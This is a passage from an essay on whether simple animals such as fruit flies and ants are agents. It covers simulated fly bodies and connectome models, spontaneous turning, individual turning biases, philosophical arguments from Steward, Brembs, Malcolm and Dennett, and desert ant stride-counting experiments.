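A simulated brain needs a simulated body to walk. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built one and trained an artificial neural network to move it like the flies in their videos. At each moment, the network receives a command specifying how the body's position and orientation should change, and computes how to move the joints. They say the network does a job like the nerve cord's but was not intended as an exact model of one. If the virtual fly veers left, it is because a command from outside the network specified that turn.

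In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed to have connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain was based on Shiu and colleagues' model and that Eon had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body. In the company's video, a virtual fly finds its way to slices of banana by taste, stops to clean off virtual dust and starts to eat.

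Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious than the announcement. The simulation alternates between the brain and the body, 15 milliseconds at a time. The activity of DNa01 and DNa02 in the brain model steers the body, and another descending neuron sets its speed. Eon chose by hand how much a given amount of firing turns the fly. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The model includes a visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

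When this virtual fly turns left because its left DNa02 neuron is active, we learn nothing new about DNa02. Experiments on real flies had already shown that the neuron is involved in steering, and the programmers built that in. Results they did not build in are more interesting, such as which taste neurons excite DNa02, since that depends on the connectome. But it is hard to tell from a video of the fly walking to a banana how much of the walking comes from the wiring and how much from the hand-picked settings and trained controllers.

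Eon also says the model largely omits hunger, learning, hormones and other internal states. These states would matter for predicting how real flies behave, just as it mattered whether Loeb's caterpillars had eaten.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team of biologists released a preprint meant as a warning. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* described the work as a worm's brain controlling a fly's body. The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons and no legs, and moves by bending its body into waves.

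In *The digital sphinx*, researchers built a network from the worm's connectome and kept its connections fixed. Trainable artificial networks carried a simulated fly's sensory signals into the worm network and the worm network's output to the fly's legs. The researchers trained these artificial networks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score, and gave high scores for moving like a real fly. After training, the virtual fly walked convincingly.

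Flies don't walk using a worm's nervous system, so the match in behaviour cannot show that the model has the right mechanism. The rules for ants at a fork raised a similar problem, but it is worse here because a trained network has very many adjustable numbers. The researchers suspect that all the useful learning happened in the added networks and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

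The researchers had not tested a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's wiring, and a reviewer for *eLife* asked them to. The test would show whether something about the worm's wiring was useful even in the wrong animal, or whether a random or shuffled network would do just as well. Another reviewer pointed out that using a worm's wiring to control a fly isn't absurd, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic, and the training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuit and used it to move the fly's legs. The reviewer doubted that this would work as easily for a task such as navigating by sight.

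In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's connectome into a trainable controller for a virtual fly. It learned to walk with less training than the other networks they tried. This suggests that the fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body. It doesn't show that the trained controller works as a fly's brain does, since a good starting point can lead to many different solutions.

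The reviewers' most awkward question was how the researchers would have known their model was wrong if they had not made it wrong on purpose. If they had used a fly's connectome, connected the senses sensibly and got the same lifelike walk, the walk would not have shown whether the wiring contributed to it. Mineault found this problem in many of the amateur projects that followed the release of the male connectome. In one, a virtual fly played *Beat Saber*, a video game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. The project's author said the fly had been overtrained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

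A better test is to interfere with the model and a living fly in the same way. If silencing a neuron in the model shortens the strides on one side, silencing it in real flies should do the same, and the modellers should not have used the result from real flies to build or train the model. The predictions about feeding neurons by Shiu and colleagues could have failed this test, so their success is more informative than a realistic gait. We can't run this test on the sphinx for DNa02, because a worm has no such neuron.

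### Why the command was issued

The most accurate of these predictions come from neurons closely connected to the muscles, and they can be made only a short time ahead. DNa02 sits in the brain, but it connects to the networks that move the legs and, in some cases, directly to the motor neurons. Its firing precedes a turn by about 150 milliseconds, or about one and a half steps. When a fly starts walking, DNa02's firing rises about 250 milliseconds before the first movement. Predicting an ant's choice from the wall it is following is less reliable, but an observer can do it before the ant reaches the fork.

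Recording further from the muscles may give more warning but make predictions less accurate. After a jump in the compass, a researcher could expect the fly to turn back, but the delay varied widely from trial to trial, and in most trials the compass did not return to where it had been. There is also more time for something to happen before the signal reaches the legs, such as a new smell or a decision to stop.

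Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which you can predict much of what the car will do without studying the engine. A passenger who watches the driver's hands can predict each turn just before it happens, but still not know where the car is going. Similarly, someone who sees the right DNa02 become more active can predict that the fly is about to turn right, but not whether it is returning to its old course, approaching a smell or avoiding heat.

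For some turns, researchers can trace the cause a step further back. The fly turned right because the PFL3 cells registered that it was facing left of its goal. This is a real explanation, because shifting the compass changes the turn as expected. But Rayshubskiy and colleagues inferred the goal from the fly's steady course rather than recording it. To explain why the fly was going that way, researchers would have to find where its brain stores the goal and what set it, perhaps long before the turn.

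## Variation that the stimulus does not explain, and whether it shows agency

Flies also turn when nothing around them has changed. Biologists call behaviour spontaneous when it changes while the stimuli stay the same, and some see such behaviour as the best evidence that simple animals are agents. They reason that if nothing outside the fly made it turn, the fly itself must have caused the turn.

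### Turning in a blank white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to find out where spontaneous turns come from. They glued each fly to a copper hook and hung it in the middle of a white drum about six centimetres across, lit from behind. The fly could beat its wings but could not rotate, and a sensor measured how hard it was trying to turn. In free flight, fruit flies go fairly straight and then turn suddenly, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. On the hook, these turns appear as short bursts of twisting force.

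Thirteen flies saw only white, whatever they did. Another 13 saw a black stripe they could steer by, and 13 more saw an even pattern of dashes. For these two groups, a computer rotated the drum in response to each fly's attempts to turn. Each fly flew for half an hour.

The flies that saw only white kept trying to turn left and right. The "robot-hypothesis", as the researchers call it, is that a brain is a device that converts inputs into outputs with some noise, so these turns would be a product of the noise. The alternative is that a circuit in the brain starts them. The researchers tried to decide between these explanations by studying the time between each fly's bursts of turning.

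If bursts came at random at a steady average rate of *λ* per second, the probability of waiting longer than *t* seconds for the next one would be e^(−*λt*). A fly that averaged one burst every five seconds would wait longer than 25 seconds only about once in 150 times. The real flies had more long waits than this formula gives.

The team also simulated more complicated noise, in which the rate of bursts changed at random, using rates taken from the flies. This noise also produced many long waits, but their order differed from that of the flies' waits. The researchers shuffled each fly's waits a thousand times and calculated a measure of the sequence's structure before and after. Shuffling usually changed the result for the flies but not reliably for the simulated noise, so how long a fly waits seems to depend partly on its earlier waits.

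One weakness of this test is that the simulation drew a fresh rate for every wait, whereas a real fly might tire over half an hour. Its waits would then be short at first and long later, and shuffling would destroy that order too. The team also tried more elaborate noise, in which chains of random processes set one another's rates. This made the simulated waits depend somewhat on earlier ones, but less than the flies' waits did. Gradual tiring could still account for part of the difference.

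Finally, the researchers used half of each record to forecast the other half, and compared two methods. One fitted a single straight-line rule to all of the earlier data, while the other gave more weight to moments when the fly had been behaving much as it was at the time of the forecast. The second method was more accurate, slightly for the waits and more clearly for the raw record of twisting force. One would expect this of a nonlinear system, roughly one in which the effect of a small change depends on the system's current state.

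Maye and colleagues concluded that an "initiator" in the fly's brain starts the turns, and that it is largely deterministic but unstable. Tiny differences grow quickly in an unstable system, as they do in the throw of a die. If an error in measuring the fly's brain doubled every second, a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend a good forecast by only about ten seconds.

The case against simple noise is fairly strong, but the case for the initiator is weaker. The researchers built a simulated fly out of three linked nonlinear parts. When they adjusted it to produce output like a real fly's, the forecasting test no longer detected any nonlinearity, and making it unstable enough for the test to detect nonlinearity ruined the resemblance. They inferred that nonlinear parts are not enough and that the fly's brain must also be unstable. They may be right, but they had no working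 model of the circuit they proposed.

### Left-turning flies and right-turning flies

Behaviour can vary within one animal from moment to moment, as in the white drum, or it can differ between animals. To study differences between animals, Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, tracked hundreds of fruit flies as they explored. Some flies strongly preferred to turn left and others to turn right, even within inbred strains whose members are almost genetically identical. Each fly kept its preference for life. The offspring of two left-turners were no more likely than other flies to favour the left, and the preference was not correlated with leg length or with how the fly folded its wings.

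The *Temnothorax* scouts seemed to share a bias to the left, but among flies the individual biases nearly cancel out. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (2022) pooled more than a decade of experiments in which flies walked around Y-shaped mazes. On average, the flies turned right 49.6 per cent of the time, so always guessing "left" would predict their turns barely better than chance.

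An observer who knew each fly's bias could predict its turns more accurately. In most of the genetic lines, the flies' biases had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2. If the biases follow a bell curve, always guessing a fly's preferred side would be right about 58 per cent of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 66 per cent with 0.2. These percentages are slightly too high, because some of the measured spread comes from counting a limited number of turns.

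The bias arises at least partly in the central complex, the part of the brain that contains the fly's compass. When Buchanan and colleagues silenced certain neurons there, flies' preferences became more extreme in both directions. In later experiments, some flies consistently favoured one side in the light and the other in the dark. In one group of neurons that carry signals out of the central complex, differences between left and right helped predict which side a fly would favour. Making these neurons more active on one side than the other shifted the fly's preference.

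Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced a different habit, how much a fly wanders as it walks between two objects, to the wiring of the brain. They put each fly alone on a platform surrounded by water, between two black stripes it could see but not reach. Biologists call this set-up Buridan's paradigm, after a medieval puzzle about choosing between two equally attractive things. The flies walk back and forth between the stripes, some keeping to a narrow path and others wandering. A fly that wanders on one day generally wanders on another.

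The team compared each fly's path with the wiring of its dorsal cluster neurons, which connect the two sides of the visual system. These neurons connect partly by chance as the brain develops, so the wiring often differs between left and right. Flies with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. Across 103 flies, the correlation between lopsidedness and the width of the path was −0.67, so lopsidedness accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in width. The researchers found this link by comparing 36 measures of behaviour with 37 measures of anatomy. That many comparisons can produce some correlations by chance, but one this strong in 103 flies is very unlikely to be a fluke.

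Silencing the neurons removed the correlation, and making the wiring more lopsided improved the flies' aim. In a related test, the researchers covered one eye of flies that had wandered widely, and these flies then kept to a narrower path. Flies picked for doing badly tend to do better next time anyway, but the effect also appeared across all 79 flies in the original group.

In 1976 John Spudich and Daniel Koshland reported that even genetically identical bacteria in the same surroundings respond to a chemical for different lengths of time, and that individual cells keep these differences. They suggested that the cells might differ because some happen to have a few more copies of a scarce molecule than others.

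### The same fly on another day

Testing the same animals again, as Hunt and colleagues propose for ants, can separate the two kinds of variation. If half the flies in a group go left 80 per cent of the time and the other half go right 80 per cent of the time, 68 per cent of those that go left first will go left again. If every fly is equally likely to go left or right each time, only 50 per cent will.

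In 1967 the geneticist Seymour Benzer tried something similar with flies in a tube that had a light at one end. Most ran to the light, but not all. When he separated those that had run from those that had not and tested each group again, the same percentage ran in both. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, one of the team behind the white-drum experiment, describes this in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) and quotes Benzer's conclusion that each fly "will make its own decision". The result shows that the flies were not divided into runners and non-runners, but it doesn't show that anything in them should be called a decision. Identical coins would give the same result if they were tossed, sorted into heads and tails, and tossed again.

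In a maze with one bright arm and one dark arm, about 70 per cent of flies choose the bright one. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, found that both lasting differences between flies and changes within each fly contribute to this split.

Changes within an animal can have a traceable cause as well. The worm *C. elegans* crawls forwards, and now and then backs up and sets off in a new direction. When it smells something attractive it backs up less, which takes it towards the source. According to *NMDAR-mediated modulation of gap junction circuit regulates olfactory learning in C. elegans*, the smell reliably quiets the sensory neuron that detects it but has a variable effect on three neurons further along. These three neurons promote backing up, and their activity tends to rise and fall together. Altering the activity of one neuron changes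 how the other two respond to the smell, and this is true for two of the three.

In 2015 Andrew Gordus and colleagues showed that much of this variation depends on what the three neurons are already doing when the smell arrives. An observer who could see the neurons' activity could often predict a response that would seem random from the smell alone. *Decoding the intensity of sensory input by two glutamate receptors* describes the connections among these neurons as a "built-in variability generator".

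### From variation to agency

These findings suggest an argument that simple animals are agents:

1. The stimulus does not fix which way the fly turns.
2. So something inside the fly fixes it.
3. So the fly fixes it.
4. Anything that fixes its own movements is an agent.
5. So the fly is an agent.

The white drum and the worm's neurons support the first claim well. The second does not quite follow from the first, since perhaps nothing determines the turn and it happens by chance. The third is harder to defend. A car with a flat front tyre pulls to one side because of something inside it, but we would not say the car chose that side. A fly that walks straight because of how its neurons happened to connect before it hatched seems similar, at least until someone shows that the rest of the fly influences where it walks.

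Even if we accept all of this, the fourth claim is false. A random-number generator with a speck of radioactive material inside produces a sequence that nothing outside it determines, but it isn't an agent.

The argument also becomes weaker as biologists learn more, if it relies on nobody knowing why the fly turned. A philosopher who cited the left-turning flies as examples of agency in 2014 would have needed other examples once researchers could shift a fly's preference by altering its neurons. But learning what causes the preference doesn't change whether a fly is an agent.

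### Brembs on useful variability

Brembs accepts that chance alone doesn't make a movement an action. He notes that nobody would hold a person responsible for harm done by random convulsions during a seizure. He argues that variability is useful to animals and that their brains control how variable they are.

He gives several examples of animals that suffer for being predictable. A fish that feels a sudden change of pressure on one side bends into a C and darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this response from the far side of the fish, so the fish darts into the snake's mouth. Painted redstarts, a kind of bird, flash their feathers to make hidden flies jump, then catch them against the bright sky. A cockroach is harder to exploit because it runs away from a puff of air at an angle that a predator can't foresee.

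Brembs's examples support his claim that animals have to balance efficiency against the danger of being predictable. They don't support his stronger conclusion that predictability can never be a stable strategy in evolution, since the responses he describes are predictable and have survived. Tentacled snakes exploit a fish's habit of darting away, but darting away presumably works well enough against most of its enemies.

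His evidence that brains control variability is more interesting. Experimenters can hang a fly on a hook and heat it with a beam whenever it tries to turn left. At first the fly turns both ways equally, and then it learns to keep to the right. Nothing outside the fly indicates beforehand that turning affects the heat, so it has to try out movements to find out. Another part of the brain slows this learning when the fly could learn from its surroundings instead, which keeps its behaviour flexible for longer. The sea snail *Aplysia* can also learn to make its variable feeding movements more regular.

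To learn which movements bring the heat, a fly has to separate changes it causes from changes that would have happened anyway. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt studied this in hoverflies walking inside a striped drum. When the experimenters rotated the drum, a fly turned with it, but the fly did not react when its own turning moved the stripes across its eyes. They then turned some flies' heads upside down and glued them in place, which swapped the left and right eyes, and these flies ran in circles. Evidently the flies had seen the stripes move during their own turns and compared that movement with the movement they expected.

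Brembs adds that an animal is the agent of a behaviour as long as no sufficient cause for it comes from outside the animal. An alarm clock is a problem for this definition, because when it rings in the morning, nothing outside it at that moment makes it ring. If we count earlier causes, such as someone winding and setting the clock the night before, then we should also count the causes that made the fly's brain what it is. If determinism is true, those causes were sufficient before the fly hatched.

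The heated fly seems more like an agent than the clock does because it tries different movements, keeps the ones that spare it the heat and drops the others, which is goal-directed behaviour in the sense used earlier. Unpredictability is not the reason, since the fly becomes more predictable once it has learned. Varying its movements helps the fly find out what works, but this would achieve little if it did not then keep the movements that worked.

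### Unpredictable to whom?

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, simulated robots that behave in varied ways without being told to explore anything specific. A small neural network moves each robot, and a fixed rule keeps adjusting the network's connections. The rule favours movements that give the robot a wide variety of sensations that it can still predict from recent ones. In one test, a simulated humanoid robot moved in a succession of patterns that depended on its body and on where it was.

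The source of the variety looks "indecipherable" to someone watching, although the program uses no random-number generator to produce it. Someone with the program and a full record of the simulation could in principle run it again and get the same movements. Both observers are watching the same robot, so their disagreement about whether it is predictable is not about how it works.

How predictable a fly is also depends on what the observer knows about it. A visitor seeing a left-turning fly for the first time has little idea which way it will go, but a student who has counted its turns all week may be right four times in five. If being unpredictable made the fly an agent, it would have become less of an agent merely because the student had recorded more of its turns.

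Maye and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that better instruments would make a noisy machine more predictable but would hardly help with an unstable brain. If they are right, the fly's unpredictability doesn't depend on who is watching, since no real observer could forecast its turns very far ahead. The same is true of the weather, so the difference between the two would have to lie in what the fly's brain does with its unstable activity, such as using it to search for food. The long waits that the team found resemble a search pattern that works well when food is scarce and scattered.

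A cockroach, too, only needs to be unpredictable to its predators. A deterministic rule that no predator could work out would protect it as well as real chance. So the fact that variability is useful is not evidence that an animal's future is undetermined.

### Settling what was not already settled

Steward thinks that agency requires an open future, since she counts only things with two-way powers as agents. A person deciding whether to raise an arm has such a power, because they could do it or not do it, even with every circumstance held fixed, and it is up to them to settle which. In *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Steward contrasts agents with oxygen and water, which rust iron whenever the conditions are right. She says that oxygen and water manifest their powers but do not exert them. She takes the idea of two-way powers from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus and extends it to many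 animals, perhaps even to a spider settling where to build its web. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defends a related view in *Free Agents* (2023), where he argues that physics leaves some outcomes open and that living things can settle them.

We can set out the argument against determinism like this:

1. To act is to settle how one's body will move.
2. Nothing can settle what is already settled.
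3. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled every movement before there were any animals.
4. So if determinism is true, no animal has ever acted.

Compatibilists, who think that agency could exist in a deterministic world, can reply that "settle" changes its meaning during the argument. In the first step it means that the animal's own workings select the movement, and in the third that the past and the laws together imply it. Both can be true at once. A chess program's rules and the position on the board imply its next move, but the program still has to compare moves, and without that comparison it would make a different move or none. Likewise, the past implies that the ant will turn left only because it implies that the ant will smell the trail and respond to it. Compatibilists can then take "the ant could have gone right" to mean that it would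 have done so if, for instance, the smell had been stronger on that side. An experimenter can test this claim, unlike Steward's version.

Steward would not accept that an animal shows agency just because it would have behaved differently in other circumstances. The same is true of a lump of copper sulphate, which would have stayed solid if nobody had put it in water. She thinks the mechanistic picture turns animals into mere places where chemical reactions happen. A compatibilist can answer that copper sulphate has no goal and does not try another route when something blocks it. Some accounts of agency rest on differences of this kind and do not require indeterminism.

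Steward's own view faces a difficulty about luck. If two ants identical down to the last molecule came to identical forks, one might go left and the other right. The first ant's hunger and memories could not explain why it went left and the other did not, because the other ant had them too. It is hard to see what makes the left turn the ant's doing rather than a chance event in its brain. Steward could say that the whole ant, and no part of it, settled the matter, but no observation could then distinguish an ant that settles its turn from one that turns by chance.

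### What evidence could bear on it

Chance events in a few molecules might tip some of a fly's turns one way or the other, but biologists know little about this. Brembs reports that plants exploit quantum effects in photosynthesis but that direct evidence of anything similar in brains has been hard to find. He adds that quantum chance must contribute something to behaviour, though nobody knows how much. Researchers have seen a process in rodent brains that amplifies small disturbances, so even a very small contribution could sometimes matter.

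Such a discovery would remove one obstacle to Steward's view by showing that the fly's turns are not all fixed in advance. It would not show that the fly settles them, since the outputs of the radioactive random-number generator are not all fixed in advance either. The white-drum experiment doesn't help her much either, because if its conclusion is right, the best-known example of spontaneous behaviour in an insect comes from a largely deterministic process.

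Evidence about what happens to chance events after they occur would be more useful. Brembs favours a two-stage model, which goes back to the psychologist William James. In this model, one process in the brain generates possible actions, partly by chance, and another selects among them according to the animal's needs and motives. Chance events in the brain therefore need not show up in behaviour, because the animal can reject an option before it moves.

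If the two stages are separate, experimenters should be able to disrupt one and leave the other working. The heat-beam experiments come fairly close to this. Flies need the enzyme protein kinase C to learn to avoid turns that bring heat. If flies without it still turn both ways as before, producing a variety of turns and narrowing them down depend on at least partly different machinery. This would not show that flies weigh an option before trying it, as the full model proposes, because these flies learn from turns they have already made.

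Evidence for two stages would help Brembs more than Steward. It could show that selection depends on the animal's needs, which a random-number generator lacks, but it wouldn't show that the options have to arise by real chance. A fly whose turns came from a deterministic but unstable circuit could try just as many turns and learn to avoid the heat just as well.

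## Whether a mechanistic explanation excludes agency

Even if chance plays a part in an ant's turn, the turn has a mechanism behind it, and some people conclude that the ant is therefore not an agent. Their reasoning, which we can call the exclusion argument, goes like this:

1. Every movement of the ant has a sufficient mechanistic cause.
2. Where a mechanism is sufficient, agency explains nothing further.
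3. We should attribute agency only where it explains something.
4. So the ant is not an agent.

"Sufficient" here means enough to produce the movement if nothing interferes, so a movement prevented by a gust of wind is not a counterexample to the first claim. Nobody has traced every movement of an ant to its causes, but research on how flies steer gives good reason to expect that someone could. One could reject the first claim by holding that some movements are undetermined, but a movement that happens by chance is no easier to attribute to the ant. Most of the dispute is about the second and third claims.

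### The man on the ladder

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm used similar reasoning about humans in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that would explain and predict every bodily movement not caused by outside forces. Suppose a man climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. We would normally say he climbs because he wants the hat and believes the ladder will get him to it. According to the theory, the state of his neurons is sufficient for each movement of his arms and legs. Malcolm inferred that the man would have made the same movements whether or not he wanted the hat, and that wanting it therefore does not explain them.

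Malcolm pointed out that asserting something is an intentional action, just as fetching a hat is, so if the theory is true, nobody can assert it. He thought this made the theory inconceivable in an important sense, and he did not conclude that nobody ever fetches a hat. He accepted, though, that his argument did not prove the theory false.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the man would have climbed whether or not he wanted the hat. Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that a law of nature might link the man's desire to the state of his neurons. If so, had he not wanted the hat, his neurons would have been in a different state, and he might have stayed on the ground. Similarly, when a brick breaks a window, the motion of the brick's molecules is enough to break the glass, but the glass would not have broken without the brick.

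Jaegwon Kim later stated the principle behind Malcolm's argument more carefully. He held that an event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. Poison and a heart attack can both explain a man's death if the poison caused the heart attack, but not if he died before touching his poisoned coffee. Explaining an ant's behavior by its hunger would conflict with explaining it by its neurons only if the hunger were separate from the neurons and the rest of the ant's body, and few people who call ants agents think it is.

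Anyone who uses the exclusion argument against ants also has to explain why it does not apply to people, whose behavior also has neural mechanisms. They might say that people act for reasons and ants do not. That may be true, but then the ant isn't an agent because it lacks reasons, whether or not anyone has found the mechanism behind its behavior.

### What Morgan's canon rules out

People who accept the third claim often cite Morgan's canon, the rule that favours lower mental faculties over higher ones when explaining what animals do. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894. His fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He then needed nearly three weeks of fumbling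 before he could go straight to the right place. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

Morgan concluded that his dog Tony had learned to open the garden gate by trial and error rather than by working out how the latch operated. But a dog that learns this way is still trying to get out of the garden. Morgan's canon helps us choose between two accounts of what an animal can do, but it gives us no reason to stop calling the animal an agent once we have found the mechanism.

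Morgan also denied that the simpler explanation is always more likely to be true. He defended the canon on the evolutionary grounds that higher faculties develop out of lower ones and an animal may have the lower without the higher. He later added that we may appeal to a higher faculty if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

Ockham's razor, the principle of parsimony that Descartes seems to have relied on, supports the third claim more directly. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, remark that under this principle we should discard dispensable concepts. They call agency dispensable if we can replace every explanation that mentions it with one that doesn't, without losing explanatory power. Whether the razor counts against the ant's agency therefore depends on whether a purely mechanistic account would leave something out.

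### The Martian who misses a pattern

Dennett thinks an ant can be an agent even if its behaviour has a mechanistic explanation. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and all three work for an ant. From the physical stance, we predict its path from the state of its molecules and the forces on them. From the design stance, we rely on what its parts are for, and expect its antennae to detect pheromone. From the intentional stance, we treat the ant as wanting to bring food home and having some idea where home is. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes him as holding that the usual justification for talking about goals is that it helps us predict and explain.

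In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she asks her husband, who is evidently bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the motion of an enormous number of particles, and cannot understand how the human did it so easily.

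The Martian can also predict how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for shares, but it will not notice that quite different movements, or somebody else placing the order, could have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, it could predict every step of a hundred ants walking back to their nest from different places, and even how each would have walked if a pebble had been in the way, but it would not notice that all the paths lead to the nest.

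One objection is that the intentional stance is informative only about the observer. Humans find it useful because they cannot do the Martian's calculation, and that inability is not a fact about the ant. If the ant were an agent merely because humans find it convenient to treat it as one, it would stop being an agent once an observer could do the calculation.

Dennett answered this in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern is real, he argued, if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one, and this can be true even if nobody has found the description. Suppose an ant meets 1,000 forks in different places and takes the branch that leads towards its nest 90 per cent of the time. Writing down "left" or "right" for every fork takes 1,000 bits. Someone with a map of the forks and the nest could use the rule to shorten the record. The uncertainty left at each fork is

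−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the record needs only about 470 bits, plus a few more for the rule. The Martian's skill at physics makes no difference to this saving.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it does not show that the pattern has anything to do with agency. An ant that turned left at 90 per cent of the forks would allow the same saving, and the swing of a pendulum allows a much greater one. Dennett's commitment to the reality of beliefs and goals has varied. *Beyond persons* (De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, 2007) describes him as moving from blunt instrumentalism, on which talk of beliefs is only a tool for prediction, to an instrumentalism with "realistic undertones" in 1991.

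### One mechanism or several

In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a test for attributing goals to animals, the unity condition, which could distinguish the ant that goes home from the ant that goes left. Under this condition, a goal explains an animal's behaviour only if no single mechanism covers all the cases that the goal covers. A thermostat may fail the test, because one metal strip that bends as it warms might account for every time the heating turns on or off. Saying that the thermostat does this in order to keep the room at 20 degrees would then add nothing to the explanation.

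The left-turning bias of *Temnothorax* scouts probably fails this test. A slight asymmetry in a scout's eyes or brain could explain all the turns that a goal of going left would explain. The scout's goal might instead be to meet its nestmates, since the researchers who found the bias thought it might help scouts meet. If so, a scout should turn right in a nest where all the other scouts kept to the right. If it still turned left, meeting nestmates would not be its goal, even if the bias benefited the colony.

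An ant can get home by using remembered views, by tracking distance and direction, or by searching. The description "it is going home" covers all three cases, which a description of any one mechanism does not. Someone who knew each mechanism but not the goal would have no reason to expect that when one stopped working, the ant would use another that led to the same place.

However, what counts as a single mechanism is not always clear. If we called the ant's whole nervous system one mechanism, no goal would ever pass. Even if we ruled that out, homing might still not pass if remembered views and distances all feed into one steering circuit, like the one in flies that compares a heading with a goal.

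The condition also seems to favour the wrong animals. An insect with a dozen separate mechanisms for getting home would pass, while one with a single, very general ability to plan routes might not, although most people would more readily call the second insect an agent. Bennett could reply that the planner's neurons would do quite different things on different trips, and that we see a single mechanism only because we describe it as one for finding routes to a goal. This seems fair, but it means that whether a goal passes the test depends partly on how finely we describe the mechanism.

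### Ants on stilts

An experiment on desert ants allows a more direct comparison between explaining behaviour by its goal and by its mechanism. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on flat ground in the Sahara, often with no landmarks. It wanders about looking for food and then runs straight home. To do this, it has to keep track of how far it has gone in each direction. If it takes steps of length *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, at angles *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on to a fixed line, its position relative to the nest is

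*x* = Σ *s*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ,  *y* = Σ *s*ᵢ sin *θ*ᵢ

and the way home is (−*x*, −*y*). Biologists call this path integration. The ant gets the angles from the sky, but for a long time nobody knew how it measured the distances.

Researchers had considered several ways an ant might measure distance. It might track the energy it used, but this was unlikely, because ants judge distance accurately even when they carry heavy loads. It might watch the ground go past, but an earlier experiment had found that this has only a small effect. The researchers moved a pattern under the ants so that they would have run 26 metres instead of ten if they relied on sight alone, but the ants ran only 11.24 metres. The ant might also register its own steps, an idea first proposed in 1904.

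In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested this idea by changing the length of the ants' legs. They trained ants to walk ten metres along a metal channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder, then glued pig bristles to the legs of some to make stilts and clipped the legs of others to make stumps. After giving each ant some food, they put the ant in a parallel channel. An ant that believes it has reached the nest area but can't find the nest paces back and forth. The researchers took the median of an ant's first six turning points as the distance at which it expected to find its nest.

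Each group had 25 ants. Ants with normal legs typically searched at 10.20 metres, those on stilts at 15.30 and those on stumps at 5.75. The researchers then returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their new legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25.

A simple formula shows why the second trip came out right. If an ant takes strides of length *a* on the way out and *b* on the way back, and takes the same number each way, then

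distance home = distance out × *b*/*a*

When the researchers altered the legs at the feeder, *b* differed from *a*. When an ant made both journeys on the same legs, *a* and *b* were equal and the error disappeared. The ants on stumps later walked the full distance on the same stumps, so injury cannot explain why they had stopped early.

The table below compares three ways of predicting the first trip home. The time and stride figures are calculated from the measured average speeds and stride lengths, starting from the normal ants' 10.2 metres.

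| | Stilts | Normal legs | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows how far away home is | 10.2 m | 10.2 m | 10.2 m |
| It walks for the same time | 9.5 m | 10.2 m | 4.6 m |
| It takes the same number of strides | 11.6 m | 10.2 m | 6.7 m |
| What the ants did | 15.30 m | 10.20 m | 5.75 m |

Only stride counting correctly predicts the direction of both errors, but it predicts their size less well. The ants on stilts went almost four metres further than their average stride length predicts. The researchers could raise their prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming that the ants ran at 0.48 metres a second, but the ants on stilts actually averaged 0.29, so the correction is unconvincing. The experiment is strong evidence that ants use their strides to measure distance, but the simple formula does not fully account for how far they went.

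"Counting" is also a loose description. *The desert ant odometer* (2007) calls the mechanism a stride integrator and reports that it takes stride length and walking speed into account. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* adds that an ant's strides vary with the load it carries. The ant evidently adjusts for some changes in its strides, but not for the change caused by gluing a bristle to its leg.

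Someone who knew only that the ant was going home could have predicted that it would run towards the nest, search when the nest was not there, and find another way round if a pebble blocked its path. But she would have had no reason to expect the ants on stilts to run past the place where the nest should be. After seeing them do so, she could say that they mistakenly believed they had not gone far enough, but to predict this mistake she would have needed to know how ants measure distance.

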